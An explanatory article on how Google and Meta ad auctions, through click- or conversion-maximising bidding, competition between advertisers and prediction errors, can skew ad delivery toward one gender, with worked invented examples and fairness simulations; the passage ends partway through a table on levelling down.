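# Why ad auctions that maximise clicks or conversions can favour one demographic group without anyone intending it

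## How an ad auction chooses who sees an ad

Google and Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, sell advertising space by automated auction. Every search on Google and every ad space in a Facebook feed sets off a new auction, in which software compares the eligible ads and selects which to show. Before the auction, the advertiser writes the ad, describes the people who may see it, sets a budget and names the result it wants, such as visits to a website. The platform then runs the auction without further input from the advertiser.

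Campaigns run this way can reach one demographic group more than another without anyone intending it. Corpus and Koenecke's *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google and wanted to reach men and women equally. The agency opened the campaign to both and stated no preference, but later found that men saw the ad noticeably more often. Meta acknowledges in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a paper by its own staff, that competition between advertisers and differences in people's interests or activity can affect who receives an ad even where the targeting options look neutral.

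Targeting here means the people the advertiser allows to see the ad, such as adults in one state or people interested in gardening. Delivery means the people the platform actually shows it to. A campaign open to every adult in a state has neutral targeting, even if its delivery favours one group. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes Meta researchers, attributes an ad's audience to both the advertiser's targeting choices and the platform's predictions about people.

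### One impression, step by step

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. On Facebook or Instagram the process starts when someone scrolling through the app is about to reach a spot reserved for an ad. Meta's software gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person and enters them in an auction. For each ad it then works out a "total value", which Meta builds from three components. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning prediction of how likely this particular person is to take that action. Ad quality is a score that draws on feedback, such as people hiding the ad, and on signs of poor quality such as sensational wording. The ad with the greatest total value appears on the screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*,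 write the rule as an equation:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate turns a price per action into a price per showing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one shop bids $2.00 for a click and Meta's model estimates a 2% chance that a certain user will click its ad. Showing the ad to that user is worth 2.00 × 0.02, or 4 cents. A second shop bids only $1.20, but the model estimates a 5% chance that the same user will click its ad, so the showing is worth 6 cents. If the two ads have the same quality score, the second shop wins despite its lower bid. Because the estimated action rate depends on both the person and the ad, the first shop can win the auction for the next user even if neither bid changes.

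On Google Search, a query starts the process. Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, uses the example of a search for "pizza delivery". Google's system finds the ads whose keywords, the search terms an advertiser has chosen, match that phrase closely enough. It discards ineligible ads, such as those that target another country. It then gives each remaining ad a score, called Ad Rank, drops those that score too low, and arranges the rest on the page in order. The next search for pizza repeats the process and may produce a different result.

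Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors that go into Ad Rank, whereas Meta gives an equation. The factors are the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, the minimum thresholds, the competitiveness of the auction, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for one click. Quality can include the expected click-through rate, which is predicted at the time of the auction and estimates how often showing the ad would lead to a click. Google, like Meta, therefore weighs a forecast of the response alongside the bid, and a good ad can take a higher position than a rival with a higher bid. The context of the search covers the search terms, place, time and device, as well as "other user signals and attributes", which Google does not itemise.

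Platforms benefit from giving likely response so much weight, because a person who keeps seeing dull or upsetting ads may stop browsing, which leaves the platform with fewer ad spaces to sell. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) describes the weighting as a subsidy. An advertiser pays less to reach people the platform considers a good match for its ad, and a poorly matched ad can lose the auction even with a comparable budget.

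The winner on Google often pays less than its bid. In an example from Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, five advertisers have Ad Ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results. Only the first two qualify. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough to beat the one with 50. The advertiser with 50 has no eligible rival below it, so it pays just enough to beat the minimum of 40. The price of a click therefore depends partly on who else is competing to reach the same person, so an advertiser can pay more for one audience than another without changing anything in its campaign.

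Google Search charges advertisers per click, so an impression that nobody clicks costs them nothing. Google's *About Manual CPC bidding* gives the example of an ad with a maximum bid of 25 cents per click. If 500 people see the ad and 23 click it, the advertiser pays at most $5.75. Meta commonly charges per impression instead. Advertisers compare costs under the two systems using cost per mille (CPM), the amount spent per thousand impressions.

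### Clicks, conversions and their rates

The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. In the 25-cent bid example, it is 23 / 500, or 4.6%.

Advertisers usually want a further action after the click, such as a purchase or a job application, which is called a conversion. In the state agency's campaigns, a conversion was a second click, on certain links within the agency's website. "Conversion rate" can mean either conversions divided by clicks (the rate per click) or conversions divided by impressions (the rate per impression). The rate per impression equals the CTR times the rate per click. Corpus and Koenecke use CVR for the rate per impression, while other writers often use it for the rate per click.

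One audience can have a higher conversion rate per click than another but a lower conversion rate per impression. Suppose an ad gets 50 clicks and 5 conversions from 1,000 impressions with one audience. Its click-through rate (CTR) is 5%, its conversion rate per click is 10%, and its conversion rate per impression is 0.5%. Another audience might click only 1% of the time but convert after 40% of those clicks. Its conversion rate per click is four times as high, but its conversion rate per impression is only 0.4%.

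### Automated bidding

Most advertisers use automated bidding instead of setting their bids by hand. They state a goal and a budget, and the platform sets each bid to achieve as much of that goal as the budget allows. According to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, more than 80% of Google's advertisers were using automated bidding in the spring of 2021.

An advertiser chooses a campaign's goal from a short list. In Google's *About automated bidding*, "Maximize clicks" is for advertisers that want visits to their site, "Maximize conversions" is for those that want sales or sign-ups, and a third option is for those that want visibility on the results page. Meta's options include link clicks, conversions and reach, which is the number of different people who see the ad at least once. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the company uses the goal to decide which people get the ad, so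 a campaign for app installations goes to people who are more likely to install the app. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* describes how the system bids high on an impression that is likely to serve the goal and low on one that is not. In a reach campaign, a person who ignores the ad still counts as a success, provided the ad was on the screen.

For a campaign that maximises conversions, Google sets a separate bid in every auction based on the predicted likelihood of a conversion. The prediction uses signals such as the device, the city, the time of day, the browser, the language setting, the exact words of the query and whether the person has visited the advertiser's site before. Google does not list gender among these signals, but its list is incomplete. Leaving gender out would not guarantee equal predictions for men and women, because the two groups may differ in the remaining signals.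 For a campaign that maximises clicks, Google does not set bids for individual auctions, according to its *Improve with AI-powered Search*. On Google Search, such a campaign is therefore probably tailored to each search less through the bid than through the expected click-through rate in Ad Rank.

Imana and colleagues point out that Meta does not tell advertisers the individual bids it makes on their behalf or what each user cost. Meta also does not disclose its estimated action rates or quality scores.

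Researchers often call all of these auctions "real-time bidding". Strictly, the term means auctions on open exchanges, where several companies divide the work. A website offers ad space through a supply-side platform, an exchange holds the auction, and demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers. Baumann and colleagues describe how Google and Meta have taken over these roles for the ads they show in their own products. Corpus and Koenecke nonetheless apply the term to Google Search. This looser usage can mislead because the bidder and the auctioneer are different firms on an open exchange, while on Google Search or Facebook a single company predicts the click, places the bid, runs the auction and writes the report.

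### Measuring delivery skew

To say that delivery is uneven, one needs a number. The usual starting point for gender is the male share of the impressions:

Male share = male impressions / (male impressions + female impressions)

Corpus and Koenecke call this ratio the skew. Delivery leans toward men if the skew is above 0.5 and toward women if it is below, but they treat delivery as even when the 99% confidence interval includes 0.5. The calculation excludes unknown users, to whom Google assigns no gender label. If an ad has 550 impressions from men, 450 from women and 300 from unknown users, the skew is 0.55, although men account for only 42% of all impressions.

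The value 0.5 was chosen because the agency wanted to reach the state's residents in proportion, and half of them are women. Delivery skew is the gap between a group's share of an ad's impressions and its share of a stated comparison population, so using a different population can change which group the ad appears to favour. The figures below are invented and describe the ad with a male share of 55%.

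| Comparison population | Men in that population | Verdict on the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the state | 50% | Skewed toward men by 5 points |
| People active on the platform | 55% | Not skewed |
| People who searched for the ad's keywords | 62% | Skewed toward women by 7 points |

All three rows are valid comparisons. A public agency can reasonably compare with residents to learn whether its message reaches the public it serves. Someone who wants to know what the auction did should compare with the searchers, because an ad on Google Search cannot reach someone who never typed a matching term. In this example, the auction would have favoured women, and the surplus of men would come entirely from who was searching.

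Meta's own measure, which dates from a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads, compares the people who see an ad with a population weighted by activity on the platform. As Imana and colleagues describe it, this population consists of everyone who fits the ad's targeting and has received at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past thirty days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they received, so heavy users count for more. Meta takes the difference between each gender's share of this population's impressions and its share of the ad's impressions, adds the absolute values of the two differences, and halves the sum. If an ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women and the comparison is 50–50, the result is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, meaning a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the comparison. An ad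 that goes mostly to women can still score zero if women receive the same share of impressions in the comparison population.

### Three sources of skew

Corpus and Koenecke name three main sources of skew. First, groups may differ in their baseline engagement rate, which is how often their members would click or convert if the platform showed the ad to all of them. A campaign set to get the most clicks or conversions then gains by favouring the group with the higher rate. Second, the platform's prediction of who will find an ad relevant may follow a stereotype and skew delivery even when the groups are equally interested. Third, through the competition effect, other advertisers may bid more for one group and make it more expensive to reach, so a limited budget buys more impressions from the cheaper group.

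These two effects can act on the same campaign in opposite directions. Women might be more likely than men to click on an ad but also more expensive to show it to. The male share of impressions then depends on which difference is larger.

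## Why maximising clicks favours one group and maximising conversions can favour another

### The bidding rule

A platform that bids on an advertiser's behalf sees far more impressions than the budget can buy, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. The rule is simplest in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The price of an impression is then the highest bid that anyone else makes for it. Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, a handbook for engineers who build bidding systems, states the problem for a campaign that wants clicks:

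Maximise the sum of xₜ × rₜ, subject to: the sum of xₜ × cₜ is at most B

In auction t, rₜ is the predicted CTR and cₜ is the highest rival bid. xₜ is 1 if the campaign buys the impression and 0 if not. B is the budget.

An impression's expected clicks per dollar is rₜ / cₜ. If a campaign bought an impression at two clicks per dollar and passed up another at four, it could get more clicks by moving the money to the second. To get the most clicks from its budget, it should therefore buy the impressions with the most clicks per dollar first and work down until the money runs out. If λ is the rate at that point, the campaign should buy an impression whenever rₜ / cₜ is greater than λ, or equivalently, whenever cₜ is less than rₜ / λ.

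The platform does not know the highest rival bid in advance, but in a second-price auction it does not need to. If it bids rₜ / λ, it wins exactly those impressions whose price is below rₜ / λ, and its own bid does not affect what it pays. Hence:

Bid per impression = predicted CTR / λ

Chen derives this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximising something under a limit. The method subtracts a penalty of λ for every dollar spent, which turns the total into a sum of separate terms, xₜ × (rₜ − λcₜ), plus a constant. The campaign can then consider each impression separately and buy it if rₜ − λcₜ is positive, with λ set so that these purchases just use up the budget. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) derives the same formula in a few lines. The solution is inexact only because nobody can buy a fraction of an impression, and by Chen's calculation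 this reduces the campaign's total by at most the click probability of one impression.

1/λ is the most the campaign will pay for one more click. If it is $1, the campaign bids 5 cents to show the ad to someone with a 5% chance of clicking and 4 cents for someone with a 4% chance. Platforms have to estimate λ. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey of the field, they can do so from past data and then correct the estimate with control loops. In Chen's account, a control loop compares actual spending with a schedule and raises or lowers the bids slightly.

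Gender appears nowhere in the rule. Its inputs are a click probability for each person and a single λ for the whole campaign.

### Paying per click gives the same rule

When advertisers pay per click, as they do on Google Search, the platform ranks ads by bid per click times predicted CTR, according to Chen. A campaign that bids a constant 1/λ per click therefore effectively bids CTR / λ per impression in each auction, as before.

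The costs match too. Suppose the strongest rival's bid is 3 cents per impression and our ad has a CTR of 5%. To beat the rival, we must pay just over 60 cents per click. One impression in twenty leads to a click, so the average cost per impression is again about 3 cents. The same budget therefore buys the same number of impressions, provided the predictions are right.

Google can therefore run a click-maximising campaign with the same bid per click in every auction, because the ranking already accounts for the CTR. This also means that an advertiser who offers $1 per click for everybody is offering more to reach some people than others.

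Some other campaign types keep the proportional form. Chen finds that when the average cost per click is capped, the best bid per click is still a constant, a weighted average of the uncapped bid and the cap. *PRO-Bid* (2026) gives a proportional rule for campaigns that maximise conversions under a target cost per conversion. First-price auctions, in which winners pay their own bids, are more complicated. *Bidding Agent Design in the LinkedIn Ad Marketplace* (2022) starts from the same value divided by λ, but lowers the bid by an amount that depends on what rivals are likely to bid. Google's and Meta's auctions also include quality scores and other adjustments, so the exact percentages below would not carry over to them, although bids would still depend on predicted response.

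### The same audience under two goals

For a conversion-maximising campaign, the only change is in what counts as a result. The probability of a click gives way to the probability that an impression leads to a conversion:

Bid per impression = (CTR × conversion rate per click) / λ

When a campaign maximises conversions, 1/λ is the most it will pay for one more conversion. Changing the goal from clicks to conversions can change which group the campaign favours, as this invented example shows. Equal numbers of men and women are online. Men click more often, but women who click are more likely to convert. The advertiser values a click at $1 in one campaign and a conversion at $10 in the other. For each impression, the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 cents, so a bid of 5 cents wins half the time and 4 cents wins 40% of the time.

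| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | 5% | 4% |
| Conversion rate per click | 10% | 15% |
| Conversion rate per impression | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Bid when maximising clicks | 5 cents | 4 cents |
| Auctions won when maximising clicks | 50% | 40% |
| Bid when maximising conversions | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| Auctions won when maximising conversions | 50% | 60% |

The click campaign's male share of impressions is 50 / (50 + 40), or 55.6%. The conversion campaign's male share is 50 / (50 + 60), or 45.5%. Both campaigns have the same ad, audience and rivals, and neither uses gender. Corpus and Koenecke offer this mechanism as a hypothesis about the state agency's campaigns, where men had the higher CTR and women had a marginally higher conversion rate per impression.

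Maximising conversions reverses the skew only if women convert often enough after clicking to make up for their lower CTR. Men's CTR is 1.25 times women's in this example, so women's conversion rate per click must be more than 1.25 times men's, which means above 12.5%. If it were 12%, the conversion campaign would bid 5 cents for men and 4.8 cents for women, and men would still receive 51% of the impressions.

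The conversion campaign's higher spending in the table does not explain why its male share differs from the click campaign's. With 1,000 auctions for men and 1,000 for women, the click campaign spends $20.50. To spend no more than that, the conversion campaign would have to cut its bids to about 4.1 cents for men and 4.9 cents for women. Both win rates would fall by the same proportion, so the male share would stay at 45.5%.

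The skew can also be large compared with what the advertiser gains from it. The click campaign gets 41 clicks for $20.50. Bidding about 4.5 cents for everyone would cost the same, reach men and women equally, and get 40.7 clicks. Optimising for clicks therefore raises the male share from 50% to 55.6% but the number of clicks by only 0.6%. The rule includes no trade-off between the skew and the extra clicks, because the audience's composition is not part of the objective.

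The advertiser might not notice this from the costs either. In the click campaign, the advertiser pays an average of 2.5 cents for each impression shown to a man and 2 cents for each shown to a woman, but 50 cents per click for both. The two groups would therefore seem to perform identically to someone who looked only at the cost per click.

### How the auction enlarges a small difference

In the example so far, a bid 25% higher wins 25% more often. That tidy proportion depends on rival bids that range evenly upward from zero. More generally, if equal numbers of men and women are online:

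Male share = men's win rate / (men's win rate + women's win rate)

A group's win rate is the fraction of its auctions in which the campaign outbids every rival. The gap between men's and women's win rates therefore depends on how many rival bids lie between the campaign's bid for a man and its bid for a woman.

Suppose rival bids are spread evenly between 3.5 and 5.5 cents. The click campaign still bids 5 cents for men and 4 cents for women, but it now wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. The male share rises from 55.6% to 75% with no change in anyone's behaviour. The conversion campaign's bid of 6 cents for women beats every rival, while its bid of 5 cents for men wins 75% of the time. Its male share is therefore 42.9%.

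In this market, the budget also affects who sees the ad, so two advertisers with the same ad but different budgets could reach very different audiences. If a smaller budget limited the click campaign to 85 cents per click, it would bid 4.25 cents for men and 3.4 cents for women. The bid for women would be below every rival bid, so the ad would reach only men. If a larger budget allowed $1.20 per click, the bids would be 6 and 4.8 cents, and the male share would fall to 61%.

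In the extreme case, the strongest rival always bids 4.5 cents. The click campaign would then win every auction for a man and none for a woman because of a one-point difference in CTR. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, criticise all auctions in which the highest bid takes the whole impression on these grounds. They imagine two job advertisers and two users, Alice and Bob, with similar education and experience. One advertiser bids slightly more than the other for Alice and slightly less for Bob. Each advertiser has treated the two people almost alike, yet Alice sees only one job and Bob only the other. If one job is much better, the small differences in bids have seriously disadvantaged whichever of them didn't see it.

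To find out how often this happens, Chawla and Jagadeesan used bids from Yahoo's search advertising in 2002 and 2003. They treated each search keyword as if it were a user and compared pairs of keywords that attracted largely the same advertisers at similar bids. In every month and at every level of similarity they examined, even when bids differed by no more than about 10%, at least 30% of the pairs had completely different outcomes, with an advertiser winning one keyword outright and losing the other. The data are old and compare keywords instead of people, so they are not evidence about gender, but they show that real bids are often close enough for a small difference to change the winner.

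The effect would be weaker if an ad's chance of appearing rose gradually with its bid. If that chance equalled the ad's share of the total bids, the click campaign, against a single rival at 4.5 cents, would appear to 53% of the men and 47% of the women. Men would then make up about 53% of its audience instead of 100%. Chawla and Jagadeesan propose a more refined rule of this kind. On the Yahoo data, it retained over 90% of the total bid value that the highest-bid-wins auction achieves, across a wide range of settings. The winner-takes-all design therefore causes the enlargement, and an auction could avoid most of it with a modest loss of bid value.

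### When one group costs more to reach

The competition effect enters through the rival bids. Return to the market in which the highest rival bid for men ranges from 0 to 10 cents, and suppose that other advertisers want women more, so that for them it ranges from 0 to 12.5 cents. The click campaign's 4-cent bid now wins 32% of the auctions for women. The conversion campaign's 6-cent bid wins 48%. Here are the male shares in all three markets:

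| Highest rival bid | Maximising clicks | Maximising conversions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 cents for everyone | 55.6% | 45.5% |
| 3.5 to 5.5 cents for everyone | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| 0 to 10 cents for men, 0 to 12.5 cents for women | 61.0% | 51.0% |

In the last market, changing the goal from clicks to conversions still reverses which gender the campaign bids more for, but no longer reverses which gender sees the ad more. The conversion campaign bids 20% more for a woman than for a man, yet 51% of the people who see the ad are men. Someone who knew only that figure might conclude that gender made no difference to conversions. Comparing the two campaigns still shows the effect of the bids, since the male share is about ten points lower when the goal is conversions.

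The prices the advertiser pays can mislead in the same way. Women's impressions are harder to win in this market, yet the click campaign pays an average of 2 cents for each of them and 2.5 cents for each man's. The campaign never pays more than its bid, so the stronger competition for women shows up mainly in the auctions it loses, and the advertiser isn't charged for those.

Competition can skew delivery even if a campaign values everyone equally. In an example from Nasr and Tschantz (2019), *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, an advertiser values men and women at 20 each, while its rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. With no other constraint, the advertiser's best strategy is to bid 20 for everyone, which wins only men. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, describe how such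 prices could arise without ill will. A clothing company targets women, which is allowed, while an employer with a similar budget targets everyone. The clothing company takes up ad space for women, so the employer's job ad goes disproportionately to men.

Rival advertisers can raise the price of reaching women without targeting women. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) gives an example in which two equally qualified software engineers see very different numbers of job ads because sellers of children's products are competing for the attention of one of them. Bids for parents of small children raise the price of reaching mothers or fathers, depending on which group does more of the relevant shopping and searching. Corpus and Koenecke cite a field test by Lambrecht and Tucker in which women cost more to reach.

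An advertiser that wanted equal delivery in such a market would have to treat the groups unequally when bidding. Livni Navon, Peale and colleagues (2023), in *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns*, show how much it can cost to insist on equal treatment in both respects. Their advertiser has $5 and faces 100 people, half of them in group A and half in group B. The price of reaching each person is as follows:

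| Price of an impression | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 25 | 40 |
| $0.40 | 20 | 10 |
| $1.00 | 5 | 0 |

If the advertiser can choose a different bid for each person, it can buy 25 impressions in each group at 10 cents and reach 50 people, the most that $5 allows. If it must bid the same for everyone, it reaches more people in group B with any bid below $1. A bid of 10 cents still buys 50 impressions, but on average about 31 of them go to group B. To reach both groups equally with a single bid, the advertiser must bid $1, which means it wins every auction, including the expensive ones, and exhausts its budget after about 21 impressions. When prices differ between groups, a campaign can therefore combine equal bids with equal delivery only by wasting money.

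### Why the algorithm needs no gender label

The worked example gave every man one click probability and every woman another, as if the platform had a record of each person's gender. Real systems make a prediction for each person from many signals, and they can produce the same result without any such record.

Suppose a click depends only on whether someone has recently visited websites about starting a business. Recent visitors click 8% of the time and everyone else 2%. Half of the men and a third of the women are recent visitors, so the average click rates are again 5% for men and 4% for women. A campaign that values each click at $1 bids 8 cents for a recent visitor and 2 cents for anyone else, whether they are a man or a woman. If rival bids range evenly from 0 to 10 cents, the campaign wins 50% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, and the male share is again 55.6%. Removing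 gender from the data would not change this result, because the bids don't depend on it.

The result is different in the market with clustered bids, where rivals bid between 3.5 and 5.5 cents. A bid of 8 cents always wins and a bid of 2 cents always loses, so the ad reaches every recent visitor and no one else. That is half of the men and a third of the women, for a male share of 60%. In the earlier case, where every man had a 5% CTR and every woman 4%, the male share in this market was 75%. The average CTRs of men and women are the same in both cases, so the averages alone cannot determine the skew.

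A change in predicted rates affects delivery to a group most when many people in that group are near the rate needed to win. Raising the visitors' CTR from 8% to 9% would increase the men's average by more than the women's, but delivery in the clustered market would stay the same because the campaign already wins all of those auctions. A small change for people with a CTR around 4% or 5% could alter delivery a great deal. Baumann and colleagues model a similar cut-off from the platform's side, in which the platform shows an ad if the click probability exceeds the value of the best alternative divided by what the advertiser pays for a click.

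Two groups with the same average CTR can still receive very different treatment. Suppose every woman has a CTR of 4%, while half of the men have 6% and half have 2%. Both groups average 4%, so comparing their averages would give no reason to expect a skew. But if the price of an impression is always 5 cents, a campaign paying $1 per click wins only the men with a 6% CTR, and its audience is entirely male. If the price is 3 cents, it wins all of the women and half of the men, and the audience is two-thirds female.

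### Mistaken predictions and early clicks

The bidding rule uses the predicted click rate, which may be wrong. Suppose men and women both click 4% of the time, but the platform predicts 5% for men. The click campaign then bids 5 cents for men and 4 cents for women, and delivery is 55.6% male, as in the worked example, even though the difference in click rates exists only in the model's predictions. The advertiser also pays more for some impressions than a 4% click rate justifies. Nobody can tell from the audience's composition alone whether the predicted difference is real. Observed click rates are of limited help, because they come only from people the auction selected.

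Predictions can be right on average for each group and still produce skew. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have a CTR of 6%, and the rest have 2%. The platform has plenty of data on men and can tell the keen ones from the others. It has little data on women and predicts 4% for all of them, which is their true average. At a price of 5 cents, the campaign wins the keen men but no women, because the model cannot tell which women are equally keen.

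Early results can contribute to such errors. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, note that if one demographic group responds better to the image in an ad, the platform's algorithm may learn the association and show the ad preferentially to that group. Chance can also start this process. Suppose both groups have a true CTR of 4%, and the ad's first 100 impressions to each group bring six clicks from men and three from women. A gap of at least three clicks in either direction would occur by chance in roughly one in three such trials. A system that treated the observed rates as the true CTRs would bid 6 cents for men and 3 cents for women.

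If rival bids range from 0 to 10 cents, the error tends to fade. The campaign still wins some auctions for women, and further clicks bring the estimate back towards 4%, though more slowly than for men because fewer women see the ad. If rival bids range from 3.5 to 5.5 cents, the 3-cent bid for women never wins. The platform keeps showing the ad to men, so its estimate for them falls to the correct 4%, and the campaign then wins a quarter of their auctions. Its estimate for women stays at 3% because it gets no new evidence about them. The audience ends up 100% male even though the groups are equally interested. An estimate that is too high wins the impressions that correct it, but one that is too low can keep the ad from winning any.

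Real platforms are probably less naive than this. They can also draw on data from earlier ads, and they can deliberately try people whom the current estimate would exclude. Chen mentions that a campaign that has to slow its spending can skip some auctions at random and bid its full amount in the others, which occasionally wins impressions that a permanently reduced bid would never win. The difficulty is worse for conversions, however, because they are rarer. At the rates in the worked example, 1,000 impressions to each group would bring about 50 clicks from men and 40 from women, but only about 5 conversions from men and 6 from women, so a couple of chance conversions could reverse the order.

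A prediction can also be skewed before an ad receives any clicks, because a platform with data on many earlier ads can base its prediction on the new ad's content. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an experiment on Facebook, found that bodybuilding and cosmetics ads with the same budget and audience settings reached different audiences from the start of delivery, before users had started to interact with them.

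### When no skew follows

The bidding rule leaves delivery even, apart from chance, if four conditions hold. Men and women must enter the campaign's auctions in the same proportion as in the comparison population. The predicted rates for the chosen outcome must have the same distribution in both groups, not just the same average. Rival bids must also have the same distribution for men and women with the same predicted rate. Finally, the budget must last all day or the two groups must be online at the same times, because a campaign that runs out of money at noon reaches only people who were online in the morning. Baumann and colleagues' simulations also produced no skew when the groups did not differ.

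Whether the second condition holds depends on the campaign's goal. If women in the worked example converted after 12.5% of their clicks, both groups would convert on 0.5% of impressions. The conversion campaign would then bid 5 cents for everyone and reach men and women equally, while the click campaign's audience would still be 55.6% male.

A reach campaign goes further by ignoring the predicted response when setting the bid, but the difference in prices between men and women remains. In the market where rival bids for women range up to 12.5 cents, a uniform bid of 5 cents would win 50% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, which again gives a male share of 55.6%.

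Delivery can also be balanced when the conditions fail. If a campaign outbids every rival for both groups, the difference between its own bids doesn't affect who sees the ad. In the clustered market, paying $1.40 per click would mean bidding 7 cents for men and 5.6 cents for women, both above the highest rival bid, so the ad would reach everyone who was online. Differences in rival bids can also cancel out differences in the campaign's own bids. If the highest rival bid ranged from 0 to 10 cents for men but only from 0 to 8 cents for women, the original click campaign would win half of the auctions in each group. Its audience would be exactly 50% male, even though it bid 25% more for each man.

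## Simulated ad markets

A platform can record whether people who saw an ad clicked on it, but not whether people who never saw it would have clicked. In a simulation, researchers set every person's click probability, so they know what the people who missed the ad would have done. Baumann and colleagues give this as a main reason for using simulations. They also point out that outsiders cannot experiment with a platform's algorithm, but researchers can make a simulated platform follow any rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a dissertation that includes the ad study, presents such work as a way to examine one source of bias at a time.

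### One ad and two groups

The simulation follows a single ad that people would benefit from seeing, such as a job ad. Whenever the ad could fill an ad space, the platform shows either that ad or the best alternative, using the click-probability cut-off described earlier. For example, if the advertiser pays $1 per click and the alternative is worth 3 cents, the platform shows the job ad to everyone whose click probability is above 3%.

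Baumann and colleagues draw the click probabilities from a power-law distribution, in which most people almost never click and a few click often. A single number, k, sets its shape, and each group's average click probability is k / (k + 1). For men they fix k at 0.05, which gives an average of 4.8%. For women they lower k in steps from 0.05 to 0.005, which reduces the average to 0.5%. They simulate 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each run and repeat each run 30 times.

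The share of a group with a click probability above a cut-off t is 1 − tᵏ. Two groups with different values of k therefore have different shares above any cut-off between 0 and 1, which makes skew unavoidable. At the widest gap, where women's average click probability is 0.5%, a cut-off of 3% means the ad reaches 16.1% of the men and 1.7% of the women, so its audience is 90% male. If women's average is 3.8%, the audience is 55% male, much as in the worked example above.

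In this simulation, the advertiser pays the same for a man's click as for a woman's. The platform already uses each person's exact click probability, so better predictions would not remove the skew.

Baumann and colleagues also simulate the competition effect. They give men and women the same click probabilities but make the alternative ad more valuable when the viewer is a woman. The job ad again reaches more men.

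### Three definitions of equal delivery

Whether delivery counts as unequal depends on what ought to be equal. The study compares three main criteria:

- Statistical parity requires the ad to reach the same share of each group. This is the criterion behind the delivery skew measure and Meta's settlement with the Department of Justice.
- Predictive parity requires the same CTR in each group among the people who see the ad.
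- Equality of opportunity requires that, among the people who would click if they saw the ad, the same share of each group does see it.

The model's formulas show how much these criteria can differ. The table covers two cases, both with the widest gap in click probabilities. In the first, the platform is free to maximise its earnings. In the second, it must meet statistical parity at the lowest possible cost.

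| | Men, no rule | Women, no rule | Men, statistical parity | Women, statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who see the ad | 16.1% | 1.7% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| CTR among those who see it | 28.9% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 3.8% |
| Would-be clickers who see it | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.8% | almost 100% |

Without a fairness rule, the audience is 90% male, yet delivery almost satisfies both predictive parity and equality of opportunity. The main difference between women and men in this market is that few women are likely to click. Those who are resemble the men who are likely to click, and the platform reaches nearly all of them.

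Closing the small gaps that remain costs the platform almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues put the loss at about 0.01% of its earnings for predictive parity, and the loss for equality of opportunity is similarly small. Statistical parity costs about 4%, because the platform has to show the ad to many women who will almost certainly ignore it. Those extra impressions also lower the women's CTR to 3.8%, which widens the gap in CTR from one percentage point to about 31.

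No technical result settles which fairness criterion is right. Someone who uses clicks to measure interest could call the 90% male audience fair. Baumann and colleagues assume that people benefit from seeing a job ad whether or not they click, and by that standard women have lost a great deal.

The 4% figure depends on a tenfold gap in average click probability. If women's average is 3.8% and men's is 4.8%, the same formulas give a cost of only about 0.1% for statistical parity. The cost rises when clicking is more common and the gap is wide. In a second set of runs, where men's average is about 28%, statistical parity costs roughly 6% if women's average is 1%. These percentages refer only to ad spaces for which the job ad was competing. Baumann and colleagues compare the 4% with an industry revenue of nearly $100 billion a year, but most of that revenue comes from ads that a parity rule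 would not cover.

The low cost of predictive parity also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the earlier example, where every man had a CTR of 5% and every woman 4%, no choice of audience could equalise the two rates without dropping one group. The simulated platform can equalise them because it can choose among people with a wide range of CTRs in each group. The simulation may overstate how well a real platform could do this, since a CTR near 29% is far above the rates of under 10% that Baumann and colleagues cite for real users.

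### Levelling down

A platform can also equalise delivery by showing the ad to fewer people. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making one group worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers raise it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Baumann and colleagues find that levelling down can be the most profitable way for a platform to comply with a fairness rule.

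This happens in the simulations when the competition effect is large. Suppose men and women are equally likely to click, the job advertiser pays 20 cents per click, and the alternative ad is worth 3 cents when the viewer is a man. The table shows the share of each group that sees the job ad as the alternative ad's value rises when the viewer is a woman.

| Value of the alternative for a woman | Men, no rule | Women, no rule | Each group, equal shares | Each group, equal shares and same total |
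|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 cents | 9.0% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| 40 cents | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |

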